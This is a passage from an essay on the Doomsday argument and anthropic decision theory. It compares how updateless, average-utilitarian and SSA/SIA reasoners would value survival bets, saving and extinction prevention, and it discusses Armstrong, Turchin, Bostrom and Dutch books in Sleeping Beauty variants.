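Gerig proposes updating on theories about the frequency, such as the theories that all civilizations are short-lived or that all are long-lived. The likelihood derived above does this for every possible value of f, so his objection doesn't apply to the 2013 paper, which he co-wrote with Olum and Vilenkin. Someone who used to reason from "about half" to near-certain doom now has to specify their uncertainty about f, and may end up with 7 percent.

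The argument also depends on SSA. Under SIA, universes where long-lived civilizations are common gain exactly as much probability from your existence as they lose from your low birth rank. Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that SIA cancels every form of the Doomsday argument, but set it aside as controversial. Gerig and colleagues disagree with one another about SIA and assume for the sake of their paper that it is wrong. This is a problem for Turchin, who calls SIA the only correct form of sampling in a multiverse. He replies that if all possible observers actually exist, your existence can't be evidence for a larger universe, so SIA no longer cancels the Doomsday argument.

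### A thousand civilizations

The first three premises concern what happens when many civilizations reason alike. A commenter on Armstrong's 2017 post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* tests this with an example. The commenter is probably Turchin, since a later comment returns to the example and mentions "what I call Meta Doomsday argument".

Imagine a universe with 1,000 civilizations. In 999 of them, extinction will come early whatever anyone does. The remaining one can survive, but only if it spends a huge amount on prevention. No civilization knows whether it is the one that can survive. Each discovers the Doomsday argument, concludes that it is almost certainly doomed, and has to choose between partying until the end and a desperate attempt at prevention. If they all reason alike, they will make the same choice, and one civilization will survive if they attempt prevention,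 while all intelligent life in the universe will die out if they party.

The commenter thinks you should party if you care only about your own civilization's well-being, and attempt prevention if you also care about the others.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Let c be what each civilization gives up to make the attempt, and B the benefit of survival to the one that can be saved. If all 1,000 make the attempt, the total gain is B − 1000c, so the policy is worth following if c is less than B/1000. A civilization that cares only about itself and ignores what the others do has a 1/1000 chance of being the one that can survive. Its expected gain from the attempt is B/1000 − c, so it should also make the attempt if c is less than B/1000. Linking the decisions multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected loss by 1,000, so the choice is the same as under ordinary expected value.

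In the prevention model, B is 999 units and the limit on c is 0.999 units. The cost is at most 0.04 units, so the selfish civilization should make the attempt if it cares about its own future generations.

Partying seems sensible because the Doomsday argument lowers the estimated chance of survival. Suppose a civilization starts with the correct 1/1000 chance of being the one that can be saved, and applies the original Doomsday argument with R = 1000. The chance falls to about one in a million, so the attempt now seems worth only 0.001 units, and the civilization will refuse to give up 0.04 units for it. If all 1,000 civilizations do this, the one that could have been saved dies out too.

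An updateless agent avoids this disaster, but so does anyone who applies SSA correctly. Each of the 1,000 civilizations has the same number of early people, and one of them can be saved, so a randomly chosen early person has a 1/1000 chance of living in that civilization. This is the cancellation that Knobe and colleagues describe. The civilizations that party ignored one another when they updated, and they could correct this mistake without adopting UDT.

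The example also raises a problem for Turchin's description of updateless reasoning, which is that agents should find the strategy under which most of them win. If all 1,000 civilizations work on prevention, 999 of them sacrifice something and get nothing back, so most would do better by partying. To recommend prevention here, you have to weigh one very large gain against many small losses, as UDT's expected utility formula does, instead of counting winners.

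Armstrong replied that the example illustrates anthropic reasoning well, but that it is an example of the presumptuous philosopher rather than the Doomsday argument. Each civilization expects to fail, and tries anyway because it hopes that another will succeed and knows that they all make the same decision. He describes the total utilitarian as acting against what seem to be the objective probabilities. With these numbers, though, the total utilitarian can accept the objective probability of 1/1000 and still find the attempt well worth making.

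Linked decisions matter more in another example from the same discussion. One participant doesn't believe that a single vote will change the result of a presidential election, but votes as if it would. Another replies that ordinary expected value is enough to justify voting. If you have a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the government spends $3.9 trillion a year, and one party would spend it 10 percent more effectively than the other, then your vote is worth about $39,000 for each year of spending. The first participant answers that this doesn't work in a 40 to 60 race, where one vote almost certainly won't change the result but the votes of a million people who reason alike might.

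This is a fair point about elections, because the result depends on many votes together. It also applies within a civilization, since a prevention program needs enough people to fund it. But distant civilizations don't contribute to a common program. Each one's survival depends on its own efforts, so learning that others are also trying doesn't change the chance that your own attempt succeeds.

An exception arises when one theory implies many more civilizations at our stage than another does. A total utilitarian's linked decision then has larger effects if the first theory is true, and the totals no longer grow in proportion. Armstrong's 2015 post, *doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, sets up such a case, with even odds that the main obstacle to civilizations is a late filter. In the example of 1,000 civilizations, the number is fixed.

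It also matters that the number of civilizations is finite. If there are infinitely many, as the universal doomsday argument supposes, the total amount of happiness is infinite whatever anyone does. Knobe and colleagues note that total utilitarianism then needs some technical repair, and that the repaired version should at least count an act as good if it makes a finite group of people happier and affects nobody else. That condition covers one civilization saving itself, but not infinitely many civilizations following a policy of sacrifice, because most of them give something up and gain nothing. You could instead compare policies by the average gain per civilization, still counting every life within each one. This again gives B/1000 − c for the example above.

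### Choosing universal risks without updating

Even if all of this is right and civilizations should work on prevention, Turchin still needs a reason for them to concentrate on universal risks, and an updateless agent cannot use the one he gives.

According to premise 2, agents should ignore what their early position suggests about their chances, but the argument for premise 4, that they should expect universal risks, starts from that position. That argument favours theories on which long-lived civilizations are rare, because a random person would be more likely to find themselves early if those theories were true. An updateless agent doesn't make this SSA update on self-locating evidence, so the theories keep their prior probabilities.

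This difference can reverse the decision. Suppose there is enough money to protect Earth from one of two hazards. The first is universal and has a prior probability of 1 percent. If it is real, it destroys nearly every civilization. The second is specific to Earth and has a prior probability of 5 percent, and other civilizations face local hazards that are just as likely to destroy them. Protection against either hazard would work perfectly, but would be wasted if the other hazard killed everyone. As before, R is 1000 and survival adds 999 units.

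Under the prior probabilities, the program against the universal hazard is worth 0.01 × 0.95 × 999, or about 9.5 units. The program against the local hazard is worth 0.05 × 0.99 × 999, or about 49 units. An updateless total utilitarian should therefore spend the money on the local hazard.

Updating under SSA on being early raises the probability of the universal hazard from 1 percent to about 91 percent, because nearly everyone is early if that hazard is real, compared with only about one person in 950 if it isn't. The probability of the local hazard remains at 5 percent, because the same share of early people face one in either case. The program against the universal hazard is then worth about 860 units and the program against the local hazard about 5, so a total utilitarian who updates should spend the money on the universal hazard. This person is not following UDT, but Turchin's recommendation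 is right for them.

Turchin recognises part of the difficulty when he writes that it is hard in updateless theories to separate the setup that all the agents share from the random information about their position, which they should ignore. He leaves open whether knowing about the Doomsday argument is a random fact about you or part of the setup. But he then says that in practice people can use the argument to learn the type and timing of a catastrophe. The universal version is supposed to indicate the type. For the timing, he uses a version whose reference class is everyone who knows about the argument, which points to a catastrophe within a few decades.

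UDT as Dai describes it doesn't need Turchin's distinction, because knowing about the Doomsday argument is part of the input. The relevant question is whether that input is more likely to occur in some worlds than in others. Turchin answers this earlier in the draft, where he remarks that by updateless logic anyone living at the beginning of the 21st century could think about the Doomsday argument, however long civilization lasts. If so, thinking about it doesn't help you decide whether the danger is universal or local.

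You could try to save the argument by giving universal risks a high prior probability. That is consistent with UDT, but the high prior would need support from something other than your birth rank, and the Doomsday argument would then add nothing to the case.

There may be evidence that some risks are common to all civilizations. Astronomers can study whether other planetary systems have more asteroids than ours, and historians can study why complex societies collapse. Turchin doubts that nuclear war is a universal risk, because it may depend on which materials a planet has. He also doubts that artificial intelligence is one, because some civilizations might manage to ban it, although he includes it in his list of candidates. He thinks a better candidate is a crisis of complexity, in which the number of possible dangers grows faster than a civilization's ability to predict and manage them.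 An updateless agent can consider all of these reasons, and none of them depends on how many people have been born so far.

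## The case that the doomsday effect comes from values, not from danger

An updateless agent learns nothing from its birth rank about how likely extinction is, but it can still act as if it expected humanity to end early. Armstrong argues that an average utilitarian agent does this because of its values, since its estimate of the danger never changes. He makes his case with bets on survival and decisions about saving for the future. Preventing extinction is a different kind of decision, and his conclusion needs some adjustment there.

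### Coupons on survival

In his ADT paper, Armstrong offers the agent a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if some unrelated event happens. Both events have probability p. A total utilitarian is indifferent between them, because each coupon adds £1 of welfare with the same probability.

An average utilitarian has to divide the £1 by the number of people who ever live, which is N(L) if humanity survives and N(S) if it doesn't. The survival coupon pays only in the long history, so it is worth

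p / N(L)

The other coupon can pay in either history, so it is worth

p × [p / N(L) + (1 − p) / N(S)]

With p = 1/2 and the usual populations of 200 trillion and 200 billion, the survival coupon is worth 0.0005 and the unrelated coupon 0.25025, in units of £1 shared among 200 billion people. The unrelated coupon is worth about 500 times as much.

The agent puts the chance of survival at 1/2 throughout, though its choice alone might suggest that it expects humanity to die out. It prefers the unrelated coupon because £1 raises the average a thousand times less when the population is a thousand times larger. Armstrong calls this "just a quirk" of average utilitarian preferences.

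### The probability an observer would infer

Armstrong's 2017 post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, works out what probability this agent would seem to assign to humanity's survival if you mistook it for a total utilitarian. You offer it a choice between a certain £1 and a larger prize that it receives only if humanity survives, and raise the prize until the agent is indifferent. A total utilitarian who thinks survival has a probability of 1/2 is indifferent at £2, so you would infer the probability by dividing £1 by the prize.

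For an average utilitarian, the certain £1 is worth (1 − p)/N(S) + p/N(L), and each pound of the survival prize is worth p/N(L). The probability you would infer is therefore

p′ = (p / N(L)) / [(1 − p) / N(S) + p / N(L)]

Multiplying top and bottom by N(L) turns this into

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)R)

which is the Carter-Leslie formula, with p as the prior probability of the long history. If p = 1/2 and R = 1000, the agent holds out for a prize of £1001, and you infer that it gives survival a probability of 1/1001. It actually believes 1/2.

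Other features of the Doomsday argument carry over. If both histories have the same population, p′ equals p. p′ gets smaller as the population of the long history grows. Bets on events unrelated to survival reveal the agent's ordinary probabilities, which the Doomsday argument also does not change.

As with Beauty's coupon, the agent's choices depend on whom it includes in the average. Suppose it counts 200 trillion other beings, perhaps animals, who exist whether or not humanity survives. The total is 400 trillion in the long history and 200.2 trillion in the short one. The ratio falls from 1000 to about 2, and the inferred probability of survival rises from 1/1001 to about 1/3. If the agent counts enough other beings, the doomsday effect disappears.

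The formulas agree because expected value multiplies probability by welfare, so dividing either one by population has the same effect. An average utilitarian divides the total welfare in each history by that history's population, while someone who applies SSA to their birth rank divides the history's probability by its population. As long as a choice doesn't affect how many people live in each history, an average utilitarian who keeps the prior ranks the options the same way as a total utilitarian who believes the Doomsday argument. They can disagree about preventing extinction, because that does affect how many people live.

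### Saving for the next generation

In an earlier model, from 2015, Armstrong uses a decision about saving instead of bets. If humanity lasts for n generations, the number of people who have ever lived is Gqⁿ, where G is a constant and q is the factor by which the total grows each generation. Humanity survives from each generation to the next with probability p. Armstrong's post introduces p as the probability of extinction, but its calculations only make sense if p is the probability of survival. The product pq has to be below 1, or the expected population would be infinite.

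Each generation has a resource that it can consume for X units of welfare or leave to its successors, who would get rX units from it. If there are no successors, the resource is wasted. A total utilitarian compares X with prX, and saves if

pr > 1

An average utilitarian also has to allow for population. Let C be the expected value of one divided by the number of people who will ever live, so that consuming now is worth XC. If humanity reaches the next generation, its prospects from there look just as they did before, except that every possible total is larger by a factor of q. The expected value of one divided by the population is then C/q. Saving is worth prXC/q, so the average utilitarian saves if

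pr/q > 1

Suppose each generation has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another (p = 0.9), the total number of people grows by 5 percent a generation (q = 1.05), and saving increases the value of the resource by 13 percent (r = 1.13). Then pr is 1.017, so the total utilitarian saves, while pr/q is about 0.97, so the average utilitarian consumes. If you mistook the average utilitarian for a total utilitarian, you would infer that they put the chance of surviving each generation at 0.9/1.05, or about 86 percent. Over ten generations, this would imply a 21 percent chance of survival instead of the true 35 percent.

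This calculation doesn't involve copies, linked decisions or uncertainty about which generation you are in. Armstrong concludes that the heavier discounting comes from average utilitarianism, and that ADT can strengthen or weaken it. If the total grows by only 1 percent in one exceptional generation, an average utilitarian considering that generation alone would save, because 1.017/1.01 is just above 1. But if all generations have to follow a single rule, one slow generation makes little difference to the best rule, and this generation consumes like the others. In a baby boom, following a single rule would weaken the discounting instead.

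The effect here is mild because population grows slowly. In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, from late 2018, Armstrong considers a single disaster with a 50 percent chance of ending humanity in ten years. The agent can consume a resource now or wait twenty years. A narrowly selfish agent who will survive if humanity does will wait if the resource more than doubles in value. With Armstrong's populations, an average utilitarian will wait only if it becomes more than 1001 times as valuable.

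### Whether this removes the danger

Armstrong concludes from the 2017 model that there is "no actual increased risk". This is true of the agent in the model, but he assumed it at the start. ADT uses only non-anthropic probabilities, so the chance of survival could not have changed.

A commenter on the 2018 post points out that the original Doomsday argument is a Bayesian update on birth rank and doesn't depend on whether anyone prefers average or total welfare. Betting on an early end because of your values is different from believing one is likely. A total utilitarian who accepts SSA will choose the same coupon as Armstrong's average utilitarian, and will believe that the chance of survival is 1/1001. Armstrong has shown that valuing average welfare is enough to produce this choice, which leaves open whether belief can produce it as well.

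Another commenter complained that Armstrong was mixing anthropics with morality. Armstrong replied that he has to, because anthropic probabilities don't mean anything by themselves. Ordinarily, you can define a probability by how much you would lose from wrong predictions. But when several copies of you make the same prediction, you have to decide whether to add up their losses or average them. Adding them gives SIA and averaging them gives SSA, so the probability already depends on how much you care about your copies.

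A third participant defended Armstrong with an example without copies. Person A guesses how a coin will land. A correct guess of heads wins $100 for A, and a correct guess of tails wins $100 each for B and C. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about B and C. This is a good answer to the complaint that values have no place in a decision theory. But A still knows that the probability of heads is 1/2, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that there is no probability to be right or wrong about. Armstrong needs that claim to dismiss the danger for someone who believes in it.

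Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, prefer methods close to Armstrong's because these avoid some self-destructive confusions. Armstrong sent the ADT paper to seven philosophy journals, but none accepted it. He recalls that reviewers either thought it unimportant or were committed to treating the subject as a matter of probabilities.

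### Average utilitarians and prevention

Coupons and savings don't affect whether humanity survives. Armstrong avoided decisions that do, because an average utilitarian's answer depends mainly on how happy future people would be. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, he wrote that selfish and average utilitarian agents are not directly concerned with human extinction and so would not take bets to prevent it, but for average utilitarians this is true only in a special case.

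In the prevention model, let an ordinary life among the first 200 billion be worth 1 and each later life be worth 1 + D. As before, c is the total cost of the program, measured in units of the total value of all lives in the short history. The cost lowers the average value of a life by c when spread over 200 billion people, but by only c/1000 when spread over 200 trillion.

| Situation | Prior probability | Average welfare if the present generation pays | Average welfare if it doesn't |
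|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 0.2 | 1 − c | 1 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 1 + 0.999D − c/1000 | 1 + 0.999D |
| Saved only by paying | 0.3 | 1 + 0.999D − c/1000 | 1 |

Paying raises the expected average by 0.2997D and lowers it by 0.2008c. So the average utilitarian pays if

0.2997D > 0.2008c

or if D is more than about 0.67c. If future lives are no better than present ones, D is zero and it pays nothing, however cheap the program is. This is the case in which Armstrong's remark holds. A total utilitarian with the same probabilities would still pay up to 299.7 units.

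Even a small improvement in future lives can meet this condition. Suppose everyone alive today gave up a tenth of all the good in their lives, which makes c equal to 0.004. Future lives would have to be only about 0.27 percent better than present ones to justify the sacrifice. An average utilitarian who expects even slow progress in living standards or medicine therefore has a good reason to make it, while one who expects stagnation has none.

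Here a larger future makes the average utilitarian more willing to act, whereas with the coupons it makes them less willing. If R were 2, the gain from paying would be 0.15D and the cost 0.6c, so future lives would have to be better by more than 4c. Raising R to 1000 lowers that threshold to 0.67c. A survival coupon gives a fixed sum to a growing number of people, but prevention creates the people who raise the average. The more of them there are, the closer the average gets to their welfare.

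An average utilitarian also has to consider the chance that humanity is doomed anyway. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the chance of being safe is 0.1, future lives have to be better by about 2c, because the cost is more likely to fall on a small population, where it lowers the average more. For a total utilitarian, the cost counts the same in every situation.

These figures apply only if extinction is painless. When Armstrong said that average utilitarians would not be concerned about extinction, he had in mind something like universal sterility. He accepts that a slow and painful collapse would be different, because the suffering would be shared among relatively few people. If the disaster harmed its victims as much as losing h units would, preventing it would add 0.3h to the expected average. Even with D at zero, an average utilitarian would pay to prevent it if h were more than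 about 0.67c, and so would readily spend a moderate sum to prevent a horrible extinction.

An average utilitarian might have an easier option than preventing the disaster. Armstrong's 2018 post gives them a reason to adopt the UN++ plan of increasing the population after a disaster, even if the plan doesn't make the disaster less likely. If the disaster is painful but leaves survivors, adding people of ordinary happiness averages the same pain over a larger population, so ten times as many people would cut the average loss to a tenth. The plan doesn't help the victims, which is a reason to doubt average utilitarianism as a guide to policy.

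Whether average utilitarians should prevent extinction also depends on whose welfare they average, and this choice can matter more than the other factors. If the average includes a vast number of animals or aliens, adding humans raises it only if human lives are better than those beings' lives on average. Suppose the others' average welfare is 0.9 on the scale above and future human lives are worth 1. Prevention then produces a gain equivalent to about 30 units and requires a sacrifice of at most 0.04, so an average utilitarian would choose it even if D were zero. If the others' average is 1.1, human survival counts as a loss of about 30 units.

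### People who care only about themselves or the living

Most people are not utilitarians of either kind. Someone who cares only about their own life will pay for prevention if the disaster might happen while they are alive. The chance that humanity needs the program is 0.3. Suppose that if humanity needs the program and doesn't fund it, this person has a 0.1 chance of losing half of their life's welfare. They should then be willing to give up 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent, of their life's welfare, provided that their decision is linked with enough others to fund the program. If the disaster would come after their death, they should give nothing.

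Someone who cares equally about everyone now alive gets the same limit as a selfish person when all of them pay an equal share. If their decisions aren't linked, a selfish person would leave the payment to others, while the person who cares about everyone would count the small improvement in eight billion people's chances. R doesn't appear in either calculation because neither person values the additional people in a long history.

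In a discussion of these models, a commenter suggested that a selfish person who accepted a Doomsday argument predicting the end within about twenty years would have to invest more in prevention, since it would mean their own death. Armstrong answered that the risk of death is the objective risk we can see, with no adjustment for any Doomsday argument. If ordinary evidence pointed to a catastrophe within twenty years, the selfish person would have an excellent reason to act.

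Selfish agents can nevertheless show a doomsday effect in ADT if they choose a policy before they know who they are. *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* illustrates this with Adam and Eve, who have a 50 percent chance of starting a line of a trillion trillion descendants. They can choose a coupon that pays them £1 if they have no descendants or one that pays £1 if they do. Since they know they are Adam and Eve, they value the coupons equally.

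Suppose that every human begins life as a rational baby who doesn't yet know their place in history. The baby is certain to be Adam or Eve in a world without descendants, but has only about a two in a trillion trillion chance of being one of them in the other world, so the second coupon is almost worthless to the baby. If the babies can make binding commitments, Adam and Eve will still value the first coupon about half a trillion trillion times as much as the second after they learn who they are. Without commitments, they go back to valuing the coupons equally.

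Nobody has been through such a stage, so present-day people who are selfish in the ordinary sense resemble the Adam and Eve who always knew who they were. An updateless agent is harder to classify, because it is supposed to follow the best policy even if it never had a chance to commit to one. Armstrong suggests that agents might adopt the babies' policy to make trade possible without threats or haggling, but he leaves this for further study.

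In an early toy model, he applied similar reasoning to paying for future people, and it favoured paying. One of two existing agents, picked at random, can pay $Y to create a third. The third agent's existence is worth $1 to each of them. Agents who also care about one another's money value the plan at 1 − Y, so they will pay up to $1. Selfish agents who don't know which of the three they are have a one in three chance of bearing the cost, so they value the plan at 1 − Y/3 and will pay up to $3. But a selfish agent who has already been asked for the money knows who will bear the cost, and should also pay no more than $1. The present generation is in that position with respect to extinction.

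### When future lives may be bad

For a total utilitarian, the case for prevention depends on future lives being worth living. If every life after the first 200 billion contained as much suffering as an ordinary life contains good, survival would subtract 999 units in the prevention model, and preventing extinction would do harm.

Uncertainty about the quality of future lives reduces the value of prevention without necessarily reversing it. With an 80 percent chance that future lives are as good as present ones and a 20 percent chance that they are equally bad, each future life has an expected value of 0.6. The program is then worth about 180 units instead of 299.7. It is worth nothing at even odds, and it is harmful if bad lives are more likely than good ones. A large R increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so a total utilitarian with this uncertainty might do better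 to spend money on improving future lives.

Armstrong describes average utilitarianism as weird and generally treats total utilitarianism as the more natural view. Many philosophers think total utilitarianism also has a serious problem, because it can imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Neither view is a neutral baseline, and someone who rejects both needs to say how they value additional people before they can use any decision theory to work out how much to spend on survival.

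### Whether to act as if the risk were higher

A commenter on the 2017 post asked Armstrong whether we still have to behave as if the risk had increased, and if so, whether that means investing in defences or partying. Armstrong replied that a consistent average utilitarian should behave as if it had, a total utilitarian should not, and selfish preferences are trickier.

For the average utilitarian, this behaviour means turning down bets on survival and leaving less to later generations, which is closer to partying. This behaviour doesn't settle how much to spend on defences, because someone who really believed the risk was higher would not base that spending on whether future lives will be better than ours. A total utilitarian can accept Armstrong's "no" and use ordinary estimates of the danger, which are enough to justify the program in the prevention model.

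## What agents who update on being early would do

Armstrong's average utilitarian acts as if humanity will end early without believing it, whereas people who accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA) do believe it. They have a good case for treating their place in history as evidence, but what they should do about extinction depends heavily on the decision theory they combine with SSA.

### Position as evidence

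*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) supports SSA with a thought experiment called the Dungeon. A hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, 90 of which are blue on the outside and 10 red. If you are one of them, you should be 90 percent confident that your cell is blue, and if every prisoner bets on blue, 90 percent of them will win.

Unlike the prisoners, we know roughly where we come in history. Bostrom's Incubator covers that case, and works like Olum's numbered rooms. A machine creates one person on tails and a hundred on heads, each in a numbered cell. If you find yourself in cell 1, SSA raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 100/101. To resist this, you have to reject the initial 1/2, as followers of the self-indication assumption (SIA) do, or refuse to update on your cell number.

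Cosmologists also need evidence of this kind. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made by somebody, if only by chance. So even a theory with the wrong strength of gravity implies that somebody will measure the value we measure. To count our measurement against the theory, we have to ask how likely it was that *we* would get it, and SSA sets this probability equal to the share of observers who would. This is a reason to use evidence about your position in some way, though it doesn't favour SSA over SIA.

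John Leslie accepts the doomsday shift and takes it as a warning that should spur people to greater efforts. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes his description of the next century and a half as "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting for many millennia. Leslie also thinks the argument is much weaker if the future isn't yet determined, which leaves more room for those efforts to succeed. Bostrom doesn't think determinism matters here.

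The doomsday shift makes a short history more likely, but history could be short because humanity failed to prevent a disaster or because nobody could have prevented it.

### Updating in the prevention model

In the prevention model, there is a 0.2 probability that humanity is doomed, a 0.5 probability that it is safe, and a 0.3 probability that it is saved only if the present generation makes a sacrifice. A total utilitarian values the long history at 1000 units and the short one at 1. The calculations below assume, as Bostrom does, that humanity is the only civilization, because the original Doomsday argument fails if there are many others.

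Someone who accepts SIA and follows causal decision theory (CDT) gets the same answer as an updateless agent. Once you know your birth rank, SIA leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, so paying is again worth 0.3 × 999 = 299.7 units before subtracting the cost.

Now take someone who accepts SSA, with all humans in the reference class, and follows evidential decision theory (EDT). This person works out how good the world would probably be given each choice. If the present generation pays, humanity has a long history unless it is doomed. SSA divides the probability of each long history by R, which is 1000, so the weights of the three situations add up to

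0.2 + 0.5/1000 + 0.3/1000 = 0.2008

To get the expected value, multiply each weight by the value of its history and then divide by this total:

(0.2 × 1 + 0.0005 × 1000 + 0.0003 × 1000) / 0.2008 = 1 / 0.2008 = 4.98

If the present generation doesn't pay, humanity has a long history only if it is safe. The weights then add up to 0.2 + 0.5/1000 + 0.3 = 0.5005, and the expected value is 1/0.5005 ≈ 2.00. So paying is worth about 3.0 units, a hundredth of its value to an updateless agent.

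A long history is worth R times as much as a short one, but the update makes it R times less likely, so these cancel and the top line comes to 1 in both cases. Paying still has some value because it raises the chance of a long history from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. If R were a billion, paying would be worth about 300 million units to an updateless agent but still only 3.0 units to an agent who updates.

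Unlike the updateless agent, this person also has to consider how likely humanity is to be doomed whatever anyone does. If the probability of doom were 0.6 and the probability of being safe were 0.1, the value of paying would fall from 3.0 to about 0.55 units. If the probability of doom were zero and the probability of being safe were 0.7, paying would be worth about 997 units, more than three times its value to an updateless agent. In that case, people could have prevented every short history, so the Doomsday argument would be a very strong reason to act.

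Leslie's reading is therefore right when the danger is preventable. However, if the chance that paying makes the difference stays at 0.3, a probability of only about 0.23 percent that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does lowers the value of paying to the updateless figure. Above that probability, someone who updates on being early values prevention less than someone who never updated. Few people who take extinction seriously could be sure enough that no unstoppable danger exists to put the probability below 0.23 percent.

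Someone who combines SSA with CDT has a stranger problem. They need probabilities for the three situations before they decide, and can't treat their choice as evidence about which situation they are in. But SSA makes these probabilities depend on how many people will ever live, which depends on whether the present generation pays. So the advice depends on what they expect to do.

- If they are sure that their generation will pay, the weights are those for paying. Humanity is almost certainly doomed, and the chance that paying makes the difference is 0.0003/0.2008, or 0.15 percent. Paying is worth about 1.5 units.
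- If they are sure that it won't pay, the chance that paying would make the difference is 0.3/0.5005, or 60 percent. Paying is worth about 599 units.

Suppose the program required the present generation to sacrifice 100 units of good. (It couldn't actually do this, since all the good in its members' lives comes to only 0.04 units.) People who expect to refuse should make the sacrifice, because they would expect the program to produce 599 units. But once they expect to make the sacrifice, they should refuse, because they would then expect the program to produce only 1.5 units. They can settle only by giving themselves about a 93 percent chance of making the sacrifice, which leaves them indifferent. Leslie's warning has the same problem. It sounds urgent to people who expect humanity to do nothing, but once they expect humanity to act, the same birth rank suggests that acting won't help.

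The reference class matters more than the choice between CDT and EDT. If it contains only people alive now, it has about eight billion members in all three situations, so your chance of being any particular one is the same in each and you learn nothing about which situation is real. The probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and paying is worth 299.7 units again. The whole reduction from about 300 units to 3 comes from including future people in the reference class.

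Bostrom suggests that a narrower reference class might be the right response to some of SSA's odd results, but says it is an open question whether such a class can support all the legitimate uses of SSA. The Dungeon and the Incubator don't require the class to include future people, since their inhabitants all exist at the same time. Cosmology is harder, because the observers a theory predicts may live at very different times.

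| Procedure for a total utilitarian | Chance of a long history if the present generation pays | Chance if it doesn't | Value of paying, before its cost | Pay if it costs 100 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | 80% | 50% | 299.7 | Yes |
| SIA with CDT | 80% | 50% | 299.7 | Yes |
| SSA with EDT | 0.40% | 0.10% | 3.0 | No |
| SSA with CDT, sure of paying | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.5 | No |
| SSA with CDT, sure of not paying | 60% | 0.10% | 599 | Yes |
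| SSA with either theory, only people now alive in the reference class | 80% | 50% | 299.7 | Yes |

At any cost the present generation could actually bear, everyone in the table pays, since even 1.5 units is far more than 0.04.

The procedures give different advice when a program is much less likely to work. Suppose the chance of being doomed is 40 percent, the chance of being safe is almost 60 percent, and the chance that paying makes the difference is one in a million. To an updateless total utilitarian, paying is worth about 2.5 percent of all the good in present lives. Someone who combines SSA with EDT would give up only about 0.016 percent. If the program cost 1 percent, the updateless agent would therefore pay for it, but the agent using SSA and EDT would not.

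An average utilitarian who updates on SSA discounts the long history twice. If this agent also uses EDT, future lives would have to be more than twice as good as ours to justify giving up a tenth of all the good in present lives. Without the update, they would have to be only about 0.27 percent better.

### Why the match from Sleeping Beauty fails

These results may seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT will pay the same price for a coupon. Briggs gives a general account of this match in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), and the account appeared as a separate paper in 2010.

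Let P(W) be the probability of world W judged from outside, N the number of times Beauty wakes in that world, and X what she gains from a bet each time she accepts it there. A halfer who follows EDT multiplies the gain by N, while a thirder who follows CDT multiplies the probability by N. Both accept the bet if

Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

Briggs proves that someone who bets this way is immune to a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. The other two combinations are vulnerable. A halfer who follows CDT never multiplies by N and loses to Hitchcock's bets, while a thirder who follows EDT multiplies by N twice and loses to a set of bets that Briggs constructs.

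In Sleeping Beauty, N is both the number of wakings that Beauty might be experiencing and the number of times she makes the decision. In the prevention model, these two numbers differ. SSA divides by everyone in the reference class, which is 200 trillion people in the long history, but most of them don't decide whether the present generation funds a program. The same eight billion people make that decision in both histories. A follower of EDT therefore can't offset the long history's lower probability with a larger number of decisions.

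The Doomsday argument more closely matches the question of what Beauty should think after someone tells her that it is Monday. The philosopher David Lewis held that she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. This is the Doomsday argument with R equal to 2, because all of Beauty's wakings are early if the coin lands heads but only half of them are if it lands tails. Briggs's rule for halfers keeps heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. So the halfers whom Briggs shows to be safe from Dutch books don't make the doomsday shift.

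There is a Dutch book against agents who update on being early. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, credits it to Kai Draper and Joel Pust and notes that it works whether Beauty follows CDT or EDT. On Sunday, she might accept a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. On Monday, after learning what day it is, she might accept another that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, which is fair if heads has a probability of 2/3. Together, the bets lose her £5 whichever way the coin lands.

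Nobody could exploit your birth rank in quite this way, since you would have to place the first bet before you were born. But Lewis's position has other problems. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams before she wakes, and gives heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming. When she then learns that someone has woken her today, principles that Lewis's followers accept require her to lower that probability. If this is right, they can't consistently start from 1/2 on waking, which is the first step in the version of Sleeping Beauty closest to the Doomsday argument.

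### Coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet:

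- Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if the second coin comes up grey.
- Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if it comes up opposite.

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 in all cases. When the coin comes up grey, she spends 44 and gets back 42. When it comes up opposite, she spends 68 and gets back 66.

The first bet is a good one, since its expected payout is 21. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the second coin came up opposite with a probability of 2/3. If she follows EDT, she takes her choice as strong evidence of what she would do in a black room, because nothing about the colour affects the decision. She therefore expects to gain 9 twice if the coin came up opposite and lose 24 once if it came up grey:

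2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

So she accepts. A follower of CDT counts only one gain of 9, expects to lose 2, and refuses.

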